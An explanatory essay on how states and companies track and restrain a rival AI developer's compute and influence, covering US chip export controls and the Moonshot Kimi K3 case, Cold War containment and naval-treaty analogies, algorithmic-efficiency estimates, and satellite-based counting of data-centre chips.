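# Monitoring and limiting a rival AI developer's gains in capability and influence without conflict

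## What is being watched and limited, and by whom

Monitoring and limiting a rival AI developer means finding out how fast it is advancing and holding back its growth without sabotage or war. A developer is any company or state project that trains advanced AI models, and a rival is the developer being watched or the state that backs it. Most of the practice developed around computer chips. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and its officials have tried since then to learn where the chips go. Governments and companies now also try to stop rivals from copying their models, and they compete to supply AI to other countries. They have also begun to discuss pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves.

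In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and within days the US government was trying to find out which chips had trained it. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chip and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". US rules bar selling the GB300, part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to Chinese firms. Schwartz reported in The Information's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips* that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, had confirmed a formal investigation.

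Later accounts conflict. Bloomberg's sources said that Moonshot had trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia H200 chips, from the generation before Blackwell, in Alibaba's cloud, according to The Next Web's summary. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement, and would not name the chip. The Information's sources said that Moonshot was pooling Blackwells from at least two Chinese cloud companies because no single one had enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. In November, loan documents surfaced for 32 servers with Blackwell chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang, rented to Moonshot by a firm whose website describes it as a distributor of drones. Moonshot disputes the documents. After Bloomberg asked about them, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Documents show Moonshot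 AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. The rental dates from August, so Moonshot cannot have used those servers to train K3, which was released in July, though they may be relevant to its next model.

Several of these accounts could be true at once. A Chinese firm may generally rent such chips abroad but may not buy them, and none of the accounts gives enough detail to show whether Moonshot broke any US rule.

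### Who watches whom

The US government's interest in Moonshot is an example of a state watching a company, and how much a state can do about a company depends on where the company is. A state can pass laws that bind domestic developers. California and New York have made large developers publish safety frameworks, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that these requirements cover even models used only internally. A government mostly has to work through suppliers to limit a foreign developer. The main American instrument is the Entity List, a register of firms that cannot receive controlled US technology without a licence.

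States also watch each other. In their annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, US intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Neither government can compel the other to disclose anything, so each has to rely on intelligence, trade policy and negotiation.

Companies also watch other companies, with much weaker tools. Anthropic has accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using 25,000 fake accounts to collect answers from Anthropic's model Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A company that suspects this can close the accounts, complain to its government and warn its competitors. American developers have begun to share such warnings, as Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Competing AI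 strategies for the US and China*.

The relations overlap. *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese officials and state media treated the charges against Moonshot as part of a wider American effort to hold back China's rise in open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. A dispute with one start-up thus became a dispute between governments. Companies can also be both allies and rivals. Alibaba is one of Moonshot's largest investors and supplies it with computing power, but Moonshot's models now outperform Alibaba's own.

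### Making a model, and the traces it leaves

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. Developers need data, specialised staff and computing power, or compute. Assembling these for a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

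Training starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Developers call everything after that post-training. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. Running the finished model also takes compute, and it takes more when the model works through intermediate steps before answering.

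| Ingredient or step | Traces outside the developer | What an outsider can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Orders, shipments, loans, buildings, power use, heat | Sale, rental, and the tools for making them |
| Data | Few, unless the data are another model's answers | Access to that other model |
| Algorithms | Publications, hiring | Very little once the idea is out |
| Pretraining | A large cluster of chips, busy for weeks or months | The supply of chips |
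| Reinforcement learning | Heavy chip use, hard to tell from other work | The supply of chips |
| Running the model | Customers, prices, waiting lists | The supply of chips, access to markets |

Chips recur in the table because they are physical objects with few makers, while most of the rest is information. Compute is therefore the natural thing to watch, but it can mislead. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company's newest model, K3.1 Pro, is the old K3 with much more post-training compute. Its score on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks rose from about 56 to 61 percent. Anyone watching only for a new pretraining run would have missed this progress. IFP notes that outsiders still understand poorly how much capability a given amount of reinforcement learning adds. Running a model is harder to hide. Demand for K3 was so heavy that Moonshot stopped taking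 new subscribers within 48 hours, a public sign that it was short of chips.

Analysts count training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ of them in 2025, according to Inside Privacy. To compare stocks of different hardware, they convert everything into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training, and a real training run might get 40 percent of that. So N H100-equivalents running for t seconds deliver roughly

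C ≈ N × t × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100. If Alibaba's 20,000 chips are H200s, they would need about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The same number of Blackwells would need less than half as long, which is one reason it matters which chips Moonshot had. The conversion is rough because it depends on which kind of performance one counts. Nvidia's H20, a chip cut down for the Chinese market, is slow at arithmetic but moves data through its memory quickly. This makes it poor for pretraining but good for running models, and Moonshot reportedly relies on it heavily to run K3.

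Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer doubles its chips and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold, but an observer who counts only chips sees a doubling. Chinese developers, who are short of chips, have worked hard on efficiency. For example, many of their models save compute by activating only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text.

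Automated AI research, the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems, could raise that hidden factor quickly. It takes skill in software engineering and what researchers call taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will arrive by 2028, according to IFP. This work is difficult for an outsider to observe because it happens inside the developer, on chips it already owns and with models it need not release.

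Open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, are at the other extreme, since anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, whose makers also publish the training data and code. A rival can test an open-weight model as thoroughly as it likes, which makes the model's capabilities easier to judge. But it has less power to limit the model's spread, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

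### Capability and influence

Capability is what a developer's AI systems, including unreleased ones, can do. Influence is power over others, gained through customers, infrastructure, standards, money or political access. The two often grow together, but either can grow without the other.

OpenAI became more capable without gaining influence when it trained an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company had come to depend on it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a graph OpenAI published of how well its models predict text after pretraining. The graph shows the unreleased model ahead of GPT-6.2, the newest one on sale. The measure ignores post-training, so it shows only part of what the model can do. Without the graph, though, few outsiders would have known how much progress OpenAI had made.

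China's open-weight models have gained influence without leading in capability. In April 2026, Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the American frontier. Yet Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. It is unclear how much power this gives Alibaba, since a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it without Alibaba's permission, and American developers earn far more from their models.

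The distinction between capability and influence matters when choosing a limit, because limiting one can increase the other. Chan attributes China's emphasis on cheap, widely adopted models partly to its shortage of chips and capital. If that is right, export controls have slowed Chinese capability gains in the short run but have also given Chinese firms a reason to seek influence through wide adoption.

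### Observing, judging, limiting, responding

An observer gathers evidence, judges what it implies about a rival's capability or influence, and applies limits. If the rival gains anyway, the observer tightens the limits, negotiates, speeds up its own work or builds defences. The rival then adapts, and the cycle repeats.

Moving from watching a company to limiting it can take years, and a supplier may act before the government does. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, came under suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips into China, which it denies. US authorities opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Seventeen months later, in November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, along with an Alibaba unit and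 five other firms, as Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*.

The loop can also stop between judging a developer and limiting it. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), a panel of US agencies approved adding more than 100 Chinese firms, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

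Limits also make later observation harder, because they give the rival something to hide. In February 2026 a US official told reporters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and would probably remove the technical signs of this, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). DeepSeek is also moving its software to Huawei chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and those chips will not appear in Nvidia's sales records.

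### Where conflict begins

An act counts as conflict if it does damage, as destructive sabotage and armed attack do. Espionage, trade controls, agreements and ordinary competition fall short of conflict, even when they are secret or hostile. IFP recommends, for instance, that American intelligence agencies collect information on the executives, research leaders and computer systems of Chinese AI companies. An agency can enter a developer's network to read its training records without this being conflict, but using the same access to corrupt a training run or wreck the machines would be.

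That boundary is clear in principle but less clear to the party under attack, which may find an intruder in its network without being able to tell what the intruder came for. A government can also strongly resent a measure that stays within the boundary and damages nothing. Beijing describes the pressure on Moonshot as containment, a strategy of tolerating a rival's existing position while blocking its expansion.

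### Who leads in December 2026

American companies lead Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware reported that in late November the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on its index of many benchmarks and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, at 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. The order at the very top is less clear. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz notes that Fable leads only at its most expensive setting and that the leading models tie at 62 at the next one down.

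The spending gap is also wide. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Chan's figures.

China leads in open-weight models. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

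## Tolerating a rival's position while blocking its growth

Containment began as an American policy towards the Soviet Union. In *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947), George Kennan, an American diplomat writing under a pseudonym, argued that Soviet leaders expected capitalism to collapse on its own, so they were in no hurry. They pushed outwards wherever they could and drew back without panic when they met firm resistance. The United States could therefore answer each advance with "counter-force", for as long as it took, and wait for strains inside the Soviet system to lead to "the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power", without having to defeat it. Kennan also warned against threats and bluster, and said American demands had to leave Moscow a way to comply without humiliation, because a government that has lost face may be unable to yield even when it wants to.

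Kennan later narrowed the idea. "Counter-force" sounded military, but in 1967 he said he had meant "the political containment of a political threat". Some scholars thought this explanation disingenuous, according to American Foreign Relations' *Containment*. He also limited where containment applied. He counted five major centres of industrial power, according to Paul Heer's *Kennan in the 21st Century*: the United States, Britain, western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union. The communists already held one, and the task was to keep them from getting another. Vietnam was not on the list, so Kennan saw no reason to apply containment there, as Time's *Swing of the Pendulum* explains. He always believed that the Soviet Union could eventually be manoeuvred back to its prewar borders, according to the US Institute of Peace, so he did not mean to accept its position for ever.

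### Why a line may be safer than rollback

A state that wants to contain a rival announces a line and leaves alone whatever the rival already holds on its own side. If the rival crosses the line, the state resists there, hard enough to make the move fail. The rival can avoid this resistance by staying where it is. Rollback, an attempt to take away what the rival already has, removes that option. The rival then loses something whatever it does, so it may do best to fight early, while it is still strong. American Foreign Relations notes that Kennan's policy appealed partly because it promised an American victory in the long run without a preventive war.

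States also have a practical reason to tolerate the AI a rival already has, because nobody can reliably take it away. The weights of the largest open models fill about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that a state that deleted a dangerous model might never be able to prove to other states that no copy remained.

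But AI also makes the bargain worse for the rival as time passes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the leader's stock grows at that rate, a rival frozen at one tenth of the leader's current stock will have less than one hundredth as many chips as the leader after two years. Unless the leader also accepts a limit, the rival falls further behind each month and has more reason to fight.

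### From the Soviet Union to AI

Mustafa Suleyman's essay *Containment for AI* (2024) took from Kennan the idea of working on every front at once, in this case through laws, treaties, engineering and company culture. But Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wanted to contain the technology, and wrote that this was not containment in the geopolitical sense. He expected AI to spread everywhere, as the printing press and the internal combustion engine had, and asked how people could keep control of it. The essay offers little guidance on what to do about a rival.

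In 2025, Steven Adler, a former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, applied the idea to the rivalry between the United States and China. He argued that this rivalry, which many people describe as a race, would not end when one side crossed a finishing line. Suppose the United States is the first to build an AI system that can disrupt nuclear command and control. China could still build one later, and it would endanger the United States even if it worked only a small percentage of the time and the American system were far more reliable. So each side needs the other never to reach certain capabilities.

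Each side would also need to know that the other had stopped. Adler called this verifiable yielding and thought researchers had badly neglected the methods for it. He doubted that the United States could count on a lead big enough to make China yield. He argued that winning would be harder than its advocates assumed, and that the same verification methods could support an agreement made before anybody had won.

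Adler's version requires less of a rival than Kennan's if the limit is set before either side reaches the forbidden capability, because neither has to give up anything it already has. It requires more if the limit is set after the United States has reached that capability, because China would then have to accept permanent inferiority in something both countries consider vital.

Anthropic takes a more one-sided position in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*. It argues that America and its allies already have the advantage and that their main task is to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Like containment, this approach leaves alone what China already has, but it sets no limit on how far America and its allies can advance.

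### Where to draw the line

The choice of line decides what the rival may keep and how the containing state will know that it has crossed.

| Line | What the rival keeps | What counts as crossing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Its present stock | Acquiring more | Better algorithms make the same chips worth more |
| Capability reached | Its present models | Building a system with a forbidden ability | Outsiders may learn of it only afterwards |
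| Pace of progress | The right to keep improving | Improving faster than the agreed rate | Somebody has to measure the rate continually |
| Foreign markets | Its home market and present customers | Winning new countries or customers | Other countries decide whom to buy from |

Most people worry about capability, but a limit on capability itself is awkward because a breach is so hard to reverse. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, while only a few chips can run it. Once the model exists, enforcement means watching every small cluster that could hold a copy. Stopping the training is much easier, so governments that care about capability end up setting their limits on chips or on the FLOP used in training.

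A limit on pace has a diplomatic advantage because both sides can keep advancing and neither has to accept a permanent cap. It works only if they can agree on a measure of progress that neither can easily manipulate.

Limiting a rival's reach in foreign markets comes closest to Kennan's original idea of denying it control of a few important places, but his own experience suggests that this is hard to do. According to Heer, Kennan wrote in 1964 that the United States, in competing with China for influence in Asia, had to work through people who were not under its power and owed it no obedience. A government choosing between an American and a Chinese AI model is likewise not under American control. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the competition depends on how widely industries adopt AI, and that the technology is too diffuse and fast-moving to contain. If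 that is right, limiting a rival matters most in foreign markets and is also hardest there.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the rival navies of the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at a cost their countries could hardly afford. In 1922, the three countries signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan three-fifths of that (315,000 tons), and France and Italy 175,000 tons each.

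The treaty broadly accepted the existing order of naval power. It listed by name the ships each country could keep, and the signatories scrapped many others, some of them half-built. Japan insisted on keeping its new battleship *Mutsu*, which the Americans had wanted scrapped, so the United States and Britain kept or built extra ships to balance it. With few exceptions, the treaty barred the signatories from starting new capital ships for ten years.

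This stopped the race in battleships, but competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. The navies soon began building cruisers of the maximum size. A conference in Geneva failed to cap their number in 1927, and the powers agreed on a cap only in London in 1930. Many Japanese naval officers resented the inferior ratio throughout. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the Washington treaty expired two years later.

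An AI agreement could limit the leading developers as well as their rivals, an approach that worked in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The strongest navies accepted limits too, so Japan did not fall further behind in battleships by complying. But a cap on one input would probably lead developers to put more effort into inputs it did not cover. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, for example, illustrates that a company can improve a model through post-training without a new pretraining run. Better algorithms can also make the same hardware several times more effective each year, a problem that the naval limits did not face.

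### How long a frozen rival stays behind

Suppose that a rival has one tenth of the leader's compute and that a limit freezes it there. Its effective compute can still grow as its algorithms improve. If efficiency rises by a factor g each year, and the leader's present advantage is a factor R, the rival reaches the leader's present effective compute after

t = 12 × ln R / ln g months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that g is about 6. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F according to

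C = k ln F + b,

where k is the gain from more compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared larger and smaller models that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimate is very uncertain because k varied so much between families of models. One version of Meta's LLaMA implied a fourfold yearly gain and another twentyfold, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. The frozen rival never catches up if k is 1, and catches up in seven months if k is 50. Published estimates also vary widely. Barnett cites figures from threefold to 60-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole of training. For pretraining, they list one estimate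 of threefold and a lower pair of 2.5-fold at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Months from one tenth of the leader's compute | Months from one hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 68 | 136 |
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 60 |
| 3-fold | 25 | 50 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 31 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 24 |

Freezing the rival at one hundredth instead of one tenth denies it nine tenths of the chips it would have under the looser limit, but only doubles the delay.

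The leader also advances during the freeze. If its algorithms improve as fast as the rival's and its chips grow 3.3-fold a year, its advantage widens from 10 times to about 46 times in the 15 months the rival needs, at the sixfold rate, to reach the leader's starting level. The freeze therefore works well for a government that wants to stay ahead, but not for one that shares Adler's concern and wants the rival never to reach some particular capability.

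To keep the rival below a fixed capability, the limit on its compute would have to shrink as algorithms improve. At the sixfold rate, the rival would have to give up five sixths of its remaining compute every year. That would amount to rollback, and would give the rival the reasons to fight that containment was supposed to avoid. Barnett concludes that a limit on training compute that applies to everybody also has to fall over time, and that governments that want restraint to last more than a few months will probably have to restrict some research as well. He thinks officials might do this by tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. This would become much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

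### Whether a frozen rival keeps improving

The calculation assumes that efficiency improves with time alone. But researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. A rival whose chip stock was frozen would have to divide it between experiments, training and customers. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale, so they assumed that it did not.

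*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that it does. An earlier study had estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much extra compute each model then needed. Even after they added other researchers' estimates for the improvements they had not tested, the total gain at that scale was less than 100-fold.

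The largest improvement was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It was about 8 times as efficient as its predecessor at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one, so its advantage grew with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, they could account for an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. Most of it came from the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data. They conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. However, their largest model had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and they did not study reinforcement learning.

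An earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), suggests the opposite. It listed 36 improvements used in two leading open-weight models and estimated the hardware their inventors had needed. Limiting every researcher to eight H100s would still have permitted about half of them. The transformer itself came from experiments on a single machine with eight older chips. These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything that companies kept secret, so they understate the compute the inventors used. The requirements are also rising, and Barnett projected that by 2028 the typical improvement would take around 1,000 H100s. A rival with a tenth of a leading developer's chips would still have many more than that.

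The two findings are compatible, because one concerns how much hardware it takes to discover an idea and the other concerns how useful the idea is. Researchers found the transformer with very little hardware, but it most helped developers who could then train huge models. A frozen rival could probably keep discovering useful ideas. It would gain less from those that need scale, and it might overlook some of them, since an idea that helps a large model a lot can do little for a small one. It could also adopt ideas that others had tested with more hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes the same point about policy, arguing that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress because some improvements help at any scale.

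Anthropic's recent progress shows how much a developer can gain without larger training runs. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, an independent evaluator, found the company improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that help from AI explained much of the speedup. This does not show that a frozen rival could do the same, because Anthropic could give more chips to experiments and to the AI systems that helped with them, while a frozen rival would have to take those chips from something else.

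A freeze at one tenth therefore probably slows a rival's algorithmic progress without stopping it. If efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year instead of sixfold, the delay would be 30 months instead of 15, which is useful but still temporary.

### Objections from the Cold War

China differs from the Soviet Union, and Kennan never thought that containment applied to it. He aimed the policy at the spread of Soviet power, and he judged correctly that Moscow would not control Beijing. Heer argues that today's China has largely merged its socialism with capitalism, promotes its system abroad mainly to make it respectable, and shares some aims with the West. According to Time, however, Kennan conceded during the Vietnam War that a united China with nuclear weapons might one day join his list of vital centres.

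The difference matters less for AI than it first appears. Adler's argument requires only that a capability would be dangerous in a rival's hands, whatever the rival believes. A government that chiefly wants security and prosperity should also be easier to bargain with than one committed to overthrowing its opponents. But Kennan's case for patience does not carry over. He thought that the Soviets had no timetable, and he expected them to weaken. AI developers are in a hurry, and there is no comparable reason to expect Chinese AI to weaken if outsiders merely stop it from advancing. Containment would provide time, which somebody would have to use, perhaps to build defences or to negotiate a limit on both sides.

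Critics also warn that containment tends to become military. Kennan came to believe this about his own policy. He wrote in 1992 that the general effect of "cold war extremism" had been to delay change in the Soviet Union, according to Responsible Statecraft's *‘Mr. X’ would not approve of China containment*. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* applies the worry to American chip controls. Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to a decisive advance using chips made there. Either side might consider a pre-emptive attack on the other's data centres.

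Kennan's own remedy was to limit containment to a few vital places and to use political means. The equivalent in AI would be to restrict a short list of dangerous capabilities and leave ordinary commercial uses alone. The retaliation that The Cairo Review describes has so far been economic, such as China's bans on exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. This is somewhat reassuring about limits on chips at the present level of AI, but it is weak evidence of how a government would behave if it thought the next few months would settle the contest.

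Finally, the contained party tends to see the policy as hostile, however carefully the other side describes it. Heer notes that Washington denies containing China, while Beijing firmly believes that it is being contained. The Cairo Review adds that the United States has lost China's cooperation on AI safety because of the controls, and that worldwide safety rules are impossible without it. Denials will not repair this, but a limit that also binds the United States might, particularly if Chinese leaders could present it at home as an agreement between equals. The naval treaty suggests that even a shared limit may not be enough, since Japan accepted one and still came to resent that its own was lower.

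## Observing computing power from outside

A government that wants to limit a rival's chips first needs to know roughly how many the rival has. Outsiders can estimate this without the rival's permission by following chips from the factory to the buyer and by looking for the buildings that house them. Researchers using public sources have traced most of the world's AI chips to an owner, but they have located far fewer, and small sites are especially hard to find.

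### From the factory to the owner

Few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce an AI treaty, argues that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor production.

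Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates chip sales from companies' financial reports and analysts' figures. In January 2026 it put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, counting chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Such a count goes out of date quickly. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

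An observer can also count a scarce part instead of the finished chip. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, which suggests that its output is roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the ratios should be 11 and 9, which would make Nvidia's output about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. This gives a fairly firm upper limit on what Huawei can make, but it leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese developers buy and rent.

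The next step is to find out who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, since the total fits the institute's earlier count. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and the rest belonged to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

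The owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the example of Google, which rents some of its chips to Anthropic, so its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use them. The best-funded American developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. For a company like Moonshot, which reportedly trains on rented chips, a perfect list of chip owners would mostly show the companies it rents from.

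### Finding the buildings

Epoch AI also keeps a dataset of AI data centres. Its researchers start with company announcements, news reports, social media posts and local records, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. After *The New York Times* mentioned Amazon sites in Mississippi, for example, they searched satellite images of Madison County and found a large patch of newly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their similarity to an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

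From above, a modern AI data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory, but it combines rows of fan-topped cooling equipment, a line of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. American data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit may give the number and size of the generators, though other countries publish less. Companies often buy enough generators to cover a site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have fewer, so estimates of demand based on permits can be too low.

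Koopmanschap and Barten put the share of the world's AI chips in identified facilities at 15 percent. That figure probably dates from the early days of Epoch AI's data center dataset, when 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The dataset now has 99 sites, most of them in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. Most of the owners don't try to hide their sites, so the rise in coverage is weak evidence of how well the same researchers would do against a secretive rival.

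### From cooling fans to chips

Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the size of a building's cooling system is a good clue to the power of the computers inside. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI found that it could predict a unit's cooling capacity from visible features, such as the number and width of its fans.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The institute used its formula to estimate the towers' combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. It checked this against a permit that gave their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

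The computers themselves draw somewhat less than this, because power supplies and lighting also give off heat:

IT power = number of cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site draws at most 1.2 times its IT power in total, and that the cooling overhead is between 1 and 1.2. The building's IT power is therefore about 175 to 210 megawatts.

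To estimate the number of chips from a site's power, the institute has to know which chips are inside. It usually infers this from its data on who owned which chips, allowing three months between sale and use. It then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per megawatt. At that ratio, the single building could hold roughly 147,000 to 177,000 H100-equivalents.

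Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. The actual error may be a little larger, because the institute tuned its cooling formula on some of the data it used to measure the error. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger mistake. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. When the researchers have several sources, they compare them. Their six estimates of total power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and they settled on 147.

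The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia where builders began clearing land in October 2023. The first AI building appeared to be running in June 2025, when coloured streaks in a satellite image indicated that the fans on its cooling towers were turning. The following March another building had its cooling towers in place, but no water vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so the researchers judged that it was not yet fully in service. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building followed in August.

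In 14 months, the estimate for the campus rose from 19,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, and its IT power rose from 42 to 170 megawatts. The calculation assumes that servers fill about 76 percent of the racks, a figure reported for the surrounding district. If that figure is wrong for this campus, the chip estimate will be wrong too, even if the images are good.

Construction gives an observer some advance notice. The Horinger site took 20 months to go from cleared land to its first working AI building, and the largest sites elsewhere take less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A developer that rents chips in an existing building can expand without giving this notice.

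### Small and hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which few buildings so small have. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A one-megawatt data centre can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1-megawatt one fits in a shipping container.

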